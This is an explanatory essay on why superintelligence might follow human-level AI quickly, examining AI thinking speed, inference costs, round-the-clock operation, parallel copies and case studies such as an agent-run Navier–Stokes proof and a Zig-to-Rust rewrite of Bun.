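# Why superintelligence could arrive quickly after human-level AI: speed, round-the-clock work and scale of computing

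## The argument and the terms it uses

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all of them. Guesses about the interval between the first AGI and the first ASI range from weeks or less to many decades. According to one old argument, the interval would be short.

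The argument rests on a difference between programs and brains. A person thinks at one speed, sleeps for about a third of the day and cannot make a second self to share the work. A program with the same abilities has none of these handicaps. Set out in steps, the reasoning goes:

1. Whoever has a human-level program can run it faster than a brain works, keep it running day and night, and start many copies of it.
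2. The brain's limits do not bind the program. A brain has to fit inside a skull, its signals travel slowly, it needs sleep, and it runs on about twenty watts.
3. More speed, more working hours, more copies and more computing power bring far greater ability.
4. The program's owners can add these resources quickly.

If all four hold, superintelligence follows soon after human-level AI.

It is close to a plain fact that computer programs can run fast, without rest and in many copies, and AI companies rely on this whenever they serve one model to millions of people at once. Most of the disagreement is about whether extra computing power would bring far greater ability, and how quickly anyone can add it. On ability, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) lean towards the argument in *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly at Google DeepMind. They picture millions or billions of human-level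 systems, each running orders of magnitude (factors of ten) faster than at first, and find it hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence. They are less sure that the growth can last, since chips, energy and money would have to grow enormously too. They also concede that adding copies does not make each copy smarter, and that brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess, however much computing power it gets.

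None of the four premises involves an AI redesigning itself. A better-known argument adds that step. In it, AI does AI research, the improved AI does that research better still, and the feedback loop becomes an "intelligence explosion". The two arguments are often made together, but one can fail without the other. Showing that self-improvement would soon stall would not show that a million fast copies of a good engineer would achieve little. Genewein and colleagues also separate the two, listing four routes from AGI to ASI: scaling up, new kinds of algorithm, groups of AI agents, and recursive self-improvement. The argument from speed, hours and copies needs only scaling and groups.

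### How far apart the two bars stand

The length of the interval between human-level AI and artificial superintelligence (ASI) depends heavily on its start and end points. Genewein and colleagues start it when AI matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They end it when AI can reliably outperform, in perhaps a tenth of the time, a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and give it the problem, and no machine could pass the test.

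For example, twenty thousand experts would do 200,000 expert-years of work in ten years, and the machine has about one year to do better. Twenty thousand expert-level copies, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would match the group, with each copy doing one expert's ten years of work in a year. Two hundred thousand copies at human speed would supply the same number of hours, but they would succeed only if ten years of work could be divided up and finished in one, and research seldom divides that neatly. An AI at the median human level would first have to become an expert for these figures to apply.

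Other authors set a lower threshold for superintelligence. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts about what would follow human-level AI, asking about machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. This standard compares machines with individual people and does not cover every profession. Genewein and colleagues themselves allow that a system that only matched experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

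Definitions of human-level AI also vary. In the Google DeepMind podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), the company's co-founder distinguished "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive things people typically can, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including developing new physics and composing great symphonies. To count as minimal AGI under Legg's test, a system must pass a large set of ordinary tasks, and a team must then spend a month or two looking for anything people can typically do that it cannot, and find nothing. The date of AGI therefore depends on the AI's weakest skill, and its other skills may be far past human level by then. This makes the interval between AGI and ASI look short, partly because much of the progress came before the system qualified as AGI. The interval would be longer if it were measured from when the AI's average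 skill reached human level. Legg similarly says that people who forecast very different dates for AGI sometimes expect the same events and are only using the word differently. He also says he has tried several times to define ASI and found a significant problem with every attempt.

### Computing and energy terms

The leading AI systems of 2026 grew out of language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text. These models now also write software, prove theorems and operate computers. A developer produces a model by training it, a one-time process that adjusts the numbers inside the model until it performs well. Running the finished model to do work is called inference, and each running instance, working on its own task, is called a copy. Models read and write in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. They normally write tokens one after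 another, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A FLOP count measures the total amount of calculation, while FLOP per second measures a machine's speed.

Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so researchers also use the term "effective compute", which counts these savings as extra hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three yearly factors: about 1.5 for cheaper computing, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. They warn that errors in the three factors also multiply.

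Two ways of using compute matter throughout the argument. Serial speed is how fast one copy of an AI gets through steps that must follow one another. Parallel work is divided among many copies running at the same time. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates the difference with a search for a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

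Power differs from energy in the same way that FLOP per second differs from FLOP. A watt is a rate of energy use, and a watt-hour is the energy used in an hour at a rate of one watt. A brain running at twenty watts uses 480 watt-hours in a day, about as much as a one-kilowatt heater uses in half an hour. To work out how much energy a chip uses on a task, one therefore needs to know how long the task takes and how many other tasks the chip handles at the same time, as well as the chip's wattage.

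### What more compute adds

Genewein and colleagues name six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers get faster or more plentiful. The right-hand column adds the human counterpart for each.

| Advantage | In an AI | In a person |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Current models take in several books in seconds | Reading one book takes hours |
| Internal processing speed | More compute speeds up thinking, through faster steps or more steps at once | The pace of thought barely changes |
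| Working memory and memorization | Large parts of the internet, with room to grow | A handful of items in mind at a time |
| Substrate independence | The program can move to a better computer, perhaps while running | One mind, one brain |
| Lossless replication | A copy keeps both the program and everything it has learned | Every child starts from the beginning |
| Sharing of experience | Copies can exchange records of what they did, and identical copies even the raw learning signal | Speech, writing and demonstration |

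The main argument depends on speed and copying. An AI's ability to change computers affects how quickly the gains arrive, because an existing AI benefits from new hardware as soon as someone installs it. Sotala, who has catalogued the advantages of digital minds, contrasts this with people, who cannot drastically upgrade their brains.

The list also includes some points against digital systems. Genewein and colleagues note that analog hardware could in principle use less energy than digital hardware. They also report an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that slow communication has been good for human thought because people can say so little per second that they have to form compact, abstract models of the world and of each other. A machine that can pass on everything may never need to form such models. Training on human writing probably transfers some of those abstractions,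 though whether it transfers enough is an open question. Sharing experience also has limits, because an agent that studies a record of another agent's decisions does not always learn what it would have learned by making them itself.

The usual reason for thinking that a bigger or faster mind can do more is the comparison with apes. In a book excerpt that AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom argues that small changes in brain volume and wiring separate human achievements from those of other apes, and that machines allow far larger changes. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of volume from that of wiring. Bostrom (1998) had already pointed out in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that whales and dolphins have much bigger cortices than people but no human-level language or abstract understanding, so size alone is evidently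 not enough. He suggested that a fairly simple difference in brain design might explain the gap. If so, whales are evidence against the idea that resources alone produce intelligence, but much weaker evidence against the claim that resources help once the design is right, and a human-level program would already have a design that works.

### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence by how they exceed human minds. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence, as Leo and Pablo define it in *Collective superintelligence*, consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer, in roughly the sense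 that people are cleverer than other animals. It can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all.

Faster hardware leads directly to the speed form of superintelligence, and more copies lead towards the collective form, but neither directly produces the quality form. Bostrom's answer, as *Superintelligence 5* summarizes it, distinguishes what a mind can do now (its direct reach) from what it can do by first building something else (its indirect reach). The three forms differ in direct reach, each being best at different tasks, but they have the same indirect reach because any of them could eventually create the others. This is reasonable to expect of minds that can do research, but it brings AI research back into the argument without establishing how long that research would take.

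The notes also rank speed above the number of minds. A group has to split up its task and spend time and effort communicating, and it can never finish an indivisible step as fast as one quick mind. The best objection is that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches. According to the notes, one fast mind could try those approaches in turn, but this is true only if it can think in such different ways.

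### From Good to Legg

The most famous passage on the subject comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People often leave out that condition when they quote the line.

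A less famous remark on the same page is closer to the argument from resources. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with the intelligence of a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that spending twice as much would produce an ultraintelligent one. Good gave no calculation for this. Although Good expected computers to send pulses about a million times faster than the brain, he concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", because the brain does so much at once. Modern AI chips support this conclusion, since they carry out thousands of operations in parallel.

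In 1998 Bostrom wrote that even if all software development stopped, a human-level AI would think twice as fast after each doubling of processor speed, which then took about eighteen months. At that pace, a tenfold gain takes about five years. A few doublings would produce "weak superintelligence", a mind with human abilities and much greater speed. The argument's weakness is its assumption that hardware progress means faster processors. In a postscript from 2000, Bostrom noted that IBM's next supercomputer would get its power from massive parallelism instead, and suggested measuring the trend in computing power per dollar. Cheaper parallel computing makes it possible to run more copies of an AI, and perhaps bigger minds, but it does not automatically make any one of them think faster.

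Bostrom's definition at the time also excluded groups such as companies and the scientific community, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Under that definition, a million copies of a human-level AI might not qualify as a superintelligence, whereas Genewein and colleagues explicitly allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances.

Legg's version, from the Google DeepMind podcast, sets one brain beside one data centre.

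| Quantity | Brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | A few pounds | Several million pounds | About 1 million |
| Signal frequency | 100 to 200 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 50 to 100 million |
| Signal speed | 30 metres per second | 300,000 kilometres per second | 10 million |

Legg summed this up as "six, seven, maybe eight orders of magnitude" on all four measures at once, and the arithmetic is right. Signals in real cables travel somewhat slower than light, but the difference hardly matters at this scale. More importantly, none of the four rows measures thought. Power and weight indicate how much hardware the building holds, whether it runs one enormous mind or many modest ones. Frequency and signal speed describe components, and a large language model needs billions of operations to produce a single token, so a component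 a hundred million times faster does not make a thinker a hundred million times faster. Legg used the figures to argue that human intelligence is not the upper limit of what is possible, and they support that claim well. Earlier in the interview, Legg listed whether the move to superintelligence would come "quickly, slowly, never" among the open questions.

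## How much faster than a brain a machine can think

Bostrom's hardware figures are somewhat more cautious than Legg's. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs through about 2 billion cycles, ten million times as many. Axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, transmit at up to 120 metres a second, and light travels 2.5 million times as fast. In the excerpt that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom also concludes from these figures that whatever a brain does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in a row, and perhaps only a few dozen, so brains have to work massively in parallel. Computers can also run long chains of steps quickly, which helps with the many important algorithms that don't split up easily into parallel parts.

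Signal speed also limits size. Two parts of a brain can exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds only if they are at most 60 centimetres apart, while two parts of a computer linked by light could do so from up to 1,500 kilometres apart.

### From clock cycles to tokens

Ege Erdil, a researcher who has worked on the economics of AI, explained in a 2024 post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, why AIs think more slowly than their chips' clock speeds suggest. Most AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose cycles last about a nanosecond, but hardly anything useful happens in one cycle. On the A100, an older AI chip from Nvidia, reading from the closest memory takes about 30 cycles, and from the next closest 200 to 350. Because these delays add up, the chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles, to multiply two matrices (grids of numbers),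 however small. A multiplication big enough to keep most of the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds.

Language models consist almost entirely of such multiplications, arranged in layers. Each layer works on the output of the layer before it, so the layers have to run in order, and the model must go through all of them for every token. Erdil's example is a model with 100 layers and two multiplications in sequence per layer:

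$$100 \text{ layers} \times 2 \text{ multiplications} \times 100\ \mu\text{s} = 20 \text{ ms per token}$$

That comes to 50 tokens a second. With the minimum delay of 4.5 microseconds, the same model would produce a token in 0.9 milliseconds, or about 1,100 a second, but most of the chip's arithmetic units would sit idle. A chip that runs more than a billion cycles a second therefore produces tens to perhaps a thousand tokens a second in a single chain of thought.

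Erdil also compared how much calculation brains and models do. On one common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. A leading model of 2024 needed between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per token, so a computer with the brain's capacity could run it at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. That conclusion goes too far, because although the comparison suggests that a brain does more calculation per second than one copy of such a model, a system that calculates less can still reach an answer sooner.

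### Why faster tokens cost more

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out what sets the pace when a company serves a model to many customers. A model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, sit in memory next to the processor. For every token, the chip has to read them and do arithmetic with them. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two determines the time per token:

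$$\text{time per token} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the number of bytes per parameter, *B* the memory bandwidth (how many bytes the chip can read per second), *b* the batch size (how many requests the chip handles together) and *C* the chip's FLOP per second. The 2 is there because each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition.

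Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on an H100, the successor to the A100. The chip can read 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so one pass through the parameters takes 21 milliseconds, which allows 47 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one customer's token takes 0.07 milliseconds, so the chip can serve about 300 customers with each pass, each at 47 tokens a second. A customer who had the chip alone would get the same speed and pay 300 times as much per token.

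Real savings from sharing are smaller than this formula implies. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests by Zhuang and colleagues in which the cost per token fell by a factor of 2.6 as the number of simultaneous requests rose sixfold, from 8 to 48.

To give each customer more speed, the operator has to divide the parameters among several chips, each of which reads only its share. But the chips also have to combine their results after every multiplication, and the more chips there are, the longer this takes. With *G* chips, *L* layers and *m* exchanges per layer, and with a batch small enough that reading takes longer than arithmetic, Erdil's simplified formula becomes:

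$$\text{time per token} = L \cdot m \cdot 2\ \mu\text{s} \cdot (\sqrt{G} - 1) + \frac{pN}{GB}$$

Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and, by Erdil's count, four exchanges per layer. At two bytes per parameter, it runs fastest on 26 H100s. Each token then takes about 2.6 milliseconds of communication and 1.6 of reading parameters, for 234 tokens a second. A hundred chips would cut the reading to 0.4 milliseconds but raise the communication to nearly 6, and the speed would fall to about 160 tokens a second. Past a certain point, spending more on GPUs makes a single copy slower.

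Bigger models are slower too. The same formula gives a ceiling of 966 tokens a second for a model with 8 billion parameters, 148 for GPT-3 and 56 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure relies on published reports of its design. As a rule of thumb for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, speed falls with the square root of size, so a model a hundred times larger runs at a tenth of the speed. If the first human-level AI is much larger than its predecessors, its speed advantage over the brain will be smaller.

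Erdil found that at a fixed cost per token, each new generation of Nvidia chips raised the speed at which models generate tokens by only about 25%, so doubling it would take about three generations. Bostrom's 1998 calculation, in which a human-level AI thinks twice as fast each time processor speed doubles, does not apply to these chips.

Still, much of the delay comes from engineering choices that engineers could change. Passing a message between neighbouring chips takes about a microsecond, long enough for light to travel 300 metres, which is much farther than the distance between chips in one machine. Software can also reduce the delay. In speculative decoding, a small model quickly drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which leaves the quality of the output unchanged. Erdil calculates that if 80% of the drafted tokens pass the check, Llama 3 70B runs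 about two thirds faster at the same cost, and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama runs twice as fast.

### Output speeds in late 2026

The leading models write about 50 to 100 tokens a second on their developers' ordinary services, according to Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which tracks more than 250 models. This is close to the speed in Erdil's 2024 example, although the models have become far more capable since.

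Customers can pay for more speed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 that runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast. In *Fast mode for API Customers*, OpenAI promises the same speed-up for GPT-5.6 Sol at $40 per million output tokens, twice the standard price that Artificial Analysis (2026) gave in September. The premium used to be higher. Anthropic's first fast mode, in February 2026, cost six times the normal price, as Willison (2026) noted in the blog post *Claude*. It was also sometimes slower than promised. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, found that its speed had fallen from over 100 tokens a second to about 70, when the standard service ran at about 40. Their firm, the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, still spent 80% of its April AI budget on this fast mode, and many of its engineers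 refused to switch to a newer model that lacked one.

Specialised chips allow much larger speedups. The chip company Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into many chips. According to Cerebras (2026), the wafer holds 44 gigabytes of memory beside its processing cores and can read 21 million billion bytes a second, more than 6,000 times as many as an H100. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a limited preview, for selected customers, of a service that uses this hardware to run GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times as fast as standard. This speedup is far smaller than the gain in memory speed, which supports Erdil's point that memory is only one of several bottlenecks.

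NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX system reduces the communication delay instead. Before a run begins, its software schedules every transfer between its 256 chips down to the clock cycle, so the chips spend no time coordinating transfers during the run. Artificial Analysis tested it with Gemma 4, a dense model with 31 billion parameters. The system was about ten times faster than the ceiling of roughly 350 tokens a second that Erdil's square-root rule implies for a model of that size on H100s.

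The table lists measured speeds alongside the maximum that OpenAI advertises for Ultrafast. The figure for Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, comes from VentureBeat.

| Model | Tokens per second | Words per second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (highest effort) | 67 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 89 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (highest effort) | 94 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | up to 750 | up to 560 |
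| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 740 |
| Celeris-1, the fastest model on the leaderboard | 1,581 | 1,190 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 2,570 |

The hardware behind the fastest rows uses memory on the chip itself, which is expensive and takes up a lot of room. Xie and colleagues note that a current GPU has 288 gigabytes of ordinary memory, over six times what a whole Cerebras wafer holds. A large model therefore needs several wafers, and each has little room for serving many customers at once. The researchers estimate that the parts for one Cerebras system cost $450,000.

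### People as a yardstick

People speak English at roughly 150 words a minute, or 2.5 a second, and read silently at about 4 a second. A fast typist types perhaps one word a second, according to an estimate in the discussion under Erdil's 2024 post. A model that writes 80 tokens a second produces 60 words a second, which is about 60 times as fast as typing, 24 times as fast as speech and 15 times as fast as reading. In Ultrafast mode, the ratios rise to about 560, 225 and 140.

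Reading is the least suitable of the three to compare with a model's writing speed, because a model reads much faster than it writes. All the words of a document are available from the start, so the model can process them in parallel.

Research on human information rates casts some doubt on the objection that people think faster than they can talk or type, and that these ratios therefore measure only the slowness of speech and typing. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a survey by Zheng and Meister described in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), compared many kinds of human behaviour, including typing, movement, perception and memory. The rate was around 10 bits a second for all of them, even though they depend on different senses, muscles and mental abilities.

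The rate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes per second. For typing, it is the number of characters per second multiplied by the information in each character, which is low because English is fairly predictable. Hitting a different key counts because it changes the text, but hitting the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not. If fingers were the bottleneck, tasks that hardly use them should have much higher rates. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through a brain implant with very many channels might eventually be as fast as a phone call.

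A model's output can be measured on the same scale. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries about one bit per letter. At 60 words a second, a model writes about 360 characters, or 360 bits, which is 36 times the human rate. This is in the same range as the ratios for speech and typing. But the measure leaves out any thinking that doesn't change what a person does, so a mathematician who sits still for an hour and then writes down a single line scores close to zero.

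### The number of steps

The same goes for models. The leading ones usually write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and its length varies greatly. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 on its highest setting took 627 seconds to begin its answer, about 35 times as long as Gemini 4 Carbon on a medium setting, which took 18 seconds. Yet the two models write at nearly the same speed, 94 and 91 tokens a second, and score nearly the same on the firm's index of intelligence, 59 and 58.

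If Opus 5.5 spent the whole wait reasoning, it wrote about 59,000 tokens, or 44,000 words, which would take a person about five hours to read aloud. Whether the model was faster than a person depends on how long the person would need to answer the same question. An expert who needed ten minutes would have taken as long as the model.

Models can also finish tasks sooner without writing faster. In OpenAI's simulations of tasks on an ordinary computer, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded more often. The two models write at similar speeds on the standard service, so Astra probably saved most of that time by taking fewer steps.

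Faster writing doesn't speed up a whole task by the same factor. Cerebras reports that GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode finished a sample of legal, financial and engineering tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard service. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, it was 6.9 times as fast. If the writing itself really ran 14 times as fast, then about 12% of the original time on the professional tasks went to other things, such as waiting for software tools. Even with instant writing, those tasks would have run less than nine times as fast. Research that has to wait for experiments speeds up even less.

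Another way to compare a model with a brain is to count the sequential steps each takes per second. A model with 100 layers that writes 80 tokens a second runs through 8,000 layers a second. Bostrom puts the brain at about 100 steps a second, which makes the model 80 times faster. A commenter on Erdil's post put the brain at 1,000 steps a second, which reduces the advantage to eight times. Nobody knows how much thinking happens in a layer compared with one round of neural firing, so neither ratio deserves much weight.

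The participants in that discussion also disagreed about whether the first human-level AI would be fast. One argued that whenever engineers have got a machine to do a task, it has done the task far faster than people. Others replied that the lead varies widely. Computers multiply numbers at least ten billion times as fast as people, but in 2024 they wrote text only about twenty times as fast. In 1997, ordinary computers could match the best chess players only with vastly more thinking time, and Deep Blue, which was about as strong as world champion Garry Kasparov, ran on a supercomputer. Chess shows that a machine can match people while it is still slow and become fast later. Language models have so far mostly done the reverse, writing quickly before they could write well, but long chains of reasoning have made this less true.

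### Ten times or ten thousand times

Proponents of a short interval assume very different multiples of human speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automated AI researchers would soon work at about ten times human speed. The models of late 2026 comfortably exceed that multiple in writing speed, even without a fast mode. The evidence is weaker for whole tasks, where speed also depends on how many steps the model needs and how long it waits for other things. Ten times is still a reasonable figure for work that is mostly reading, reasoning and writing, and Ultrafast mode suggests that somewhat more is already possible for those who can get access.

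Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a much higher figure, 10,000 times human speed, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire about a hundred times a second, and allow a thousand transistor operations, one after another, for the work of a single neural spike. They consider this allowance generous because biological computation tends to be parallel and seldom needs long chains of sequential steps.

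They present this as a point about what physics allows, and it is hard to fault on those terms, but it does not describe how any existing AI runs. At 10,000 times the speed of speech, a model would write about 33,000 tokens a second, around 400 times as fast as the leading models on their ordinary services and 44 times as fast as Ultrafast mode. The small Gemma model on Groq chips already writes 1,000 times as fast as people talk, so the figure is more plausible for text than it may seem, but Gemma is far less capable than the best models. If ordinary GPUs got 25% faster each generation, they would need about 27 generations to become 400 times as fast.

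Getting there sooner would take a different kind of machine. Under Erdil's post, a commenter who works on AI chips described one in which every connection in the model has its own multiplier, much as every connection in the brain has its own synapse. An H100 has about 564,000 multipliers, each of which has to handle many connections in turn. A model with 175 billion parameters would need about 310,000 times as many, and the commenter thought the resulting machine could run a million times as fast as a brain. Another participant objected that a version with 10<sup>15</sup> multipliers, on the scale of the brain's synapses, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes over three microseconds to cross a kilometre, so the machine could not keep a common clock faster than about 300,000 cycles a second. The commenter answered that it wouldn't need a common clock, because engineers could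 spread the layers over thousands of chips connected by optical links. Signals would still have to pass through all the layers in order, and nobody has built anything like it at this scale.

The commenter didn't expect anyone to build it soon, because the same silicon and electricity earn far more when many slower copies share them than when they run a single very fast one.

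## What working around the clock adds

A machine can finish a job sooner than a person without thinking any faster, because it can work longer hours. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so a machine that never stops works 4.2 times as long. Over a year, holidays and sick days reduce the employee's total to about 1,800 hours, while the machine works 8,760, or 4.9 times as many.

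Longer hours multiply with serial speed. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours at human speed, in steps that one worker has to do in order. The calendar time is

$$\text{days} = \frac{7 \times 1{,}000}{\text{hours worked per week} \times \text{speed}}$$

| Worker | Hours per week | Speed | Calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 40 | 1 | 175 |
| Machine at human speed | 168 | 1 | 42 |
| Fast machine in office hours | 40 | 10 | 17.5 |
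| Fast machine, running nonstop | 168 | 10 | 4.2 |

Longer hours also make it easier to pass Genewein and colleagues' test for superintelligence. The twenty thousand copies would need to run at ten times human speed to match the group of experts if they kept the experts' working hours, but only about twice human speed if they never stopped.

### A gain that comes only once

Running a machine continuously instead of 40 hours a week multiplies its working time by 4.2. This gain is available only once, because a week has 168 hours, while speed and the number of copies can keep growing. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute increases by the same factor in seven and a half months.

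Employers already get some of the benefit of round-the-clock work through shifts. Hospitals and power stations never close, and keeping one post staffed day and night takes 4.2 full-time people. A software company with offices on three continents can pass a task westward at the end of each day. Shifts finish a project sooner, but they don't make anyone on the team more capable. Even a person who worked around the clock would only fit a forty-year career into about eight years, and would end it roughly as capable as a very experienced colleague.

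The factor is useful for converting a number of AI copies into an equivalent number of employees. An agent is a copy that can use tools and carry out a task by itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agents' time for every workday of their own. That is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent per researcher running day and night. Until June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the staff.

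### No handovers

When people work in shifts, whoever takes over a half-finished proof or program has to learn what the last person tried and why, and some of that never gets into the notes. A copy of an AI system doesn't tire or work in shifts, so it avoids these handovers.

A model can also pause during a task without losing its working memory. This memory is its context, the text it can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the documents it has read and its own earlier steps. An operator can save the context, use the chips for something else for a month, then reload the context and have the model continue from the same word.

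New copies also come already trained, while a new engineer needs about twenty years of schooling. The operator can replace every copy with a better-trained model in the middle of a project, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

### A proof in 88 hours

OpenAI had set groups of agents to work on the open Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. About 88 hours after the first agents started, one group proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a fluid that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had around 10,000 agents running at once. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result settles the problem as officially worded,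 although Scientific American notes that it depends on an outside force that many experts would leave out.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The staff gave groups of agents different versions of the problem. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from the other prize problems and gave them that solution to build on. Later, the staff shared each group's most useful ideas with the others. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model as soon as it was available.

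Eighty-eight hours is eleven eight-hour working days, so agents that kept office hours and started on the same Tuesday, 1 September, would have finished in the middle of the month instead of on Saturday the 5th. The agents' writing speed contributed little. They produced about 130 billion tokens on the problem, or 41 tokens a second each if 10,000 of them ran throughout, which is somewhat slower than the leading models write on their ordinary services.

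The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sees persistence as one of the main strengths of current AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he cites the 88-hour proof as a sign of how far persistence now gets AI on well-defined problems. But the run also used a very large number of agents and an exceptionally strong model, so we can't tell from it how far persistence alone would have got.

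### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, who now works at Anthropic, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the original had 535,496 lines, and a small team would have needed a year to rewrite it. A pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did it in 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies working at once.

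Sumner and the model spent about three hours working out how to translate each Zig pattern. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* remarks that the resulting instructions make sense to a Rust expert, so this was skilled work. Sumner then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. The copies ran in about 50 scripted loops, in which one copy wrote or fixed code, at least two others looked for faults in it and another applied the corrections. Sumner read the output on most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, Sumner changed the loop and left the copies to fix the code.

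If Sumner's estimate of a year for the human team is right, doing the work in eleven days was a speedup of about 33 times. Longer hours account for a factor of four to five, and speed and the number of copies together for the remaining factor of seven or eight. The log of changes shows work at night, including 602 changes between one and three in the morning on 6 May.

The new version passed Bun's entire test suite before Sumner adopted it. Anthropic reports that 19 faults appeared afterwards and that developers have fixed them all. By July, the new version had been running inside Anthropic's coding tool for nearly a month, and Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as saying that "barely anyone noticed".

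### How long a task a model can finish

Both projects were unusual, and their operators chose them partly because a computer could check the result. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, takes a more systematic approach. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They then estimated each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long experts take, that the model completes half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert ten hours, whether the model needs twenty minutes or two days.

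The best models of early 2025 could finish tasks that take a person about 110 minutes, and that length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

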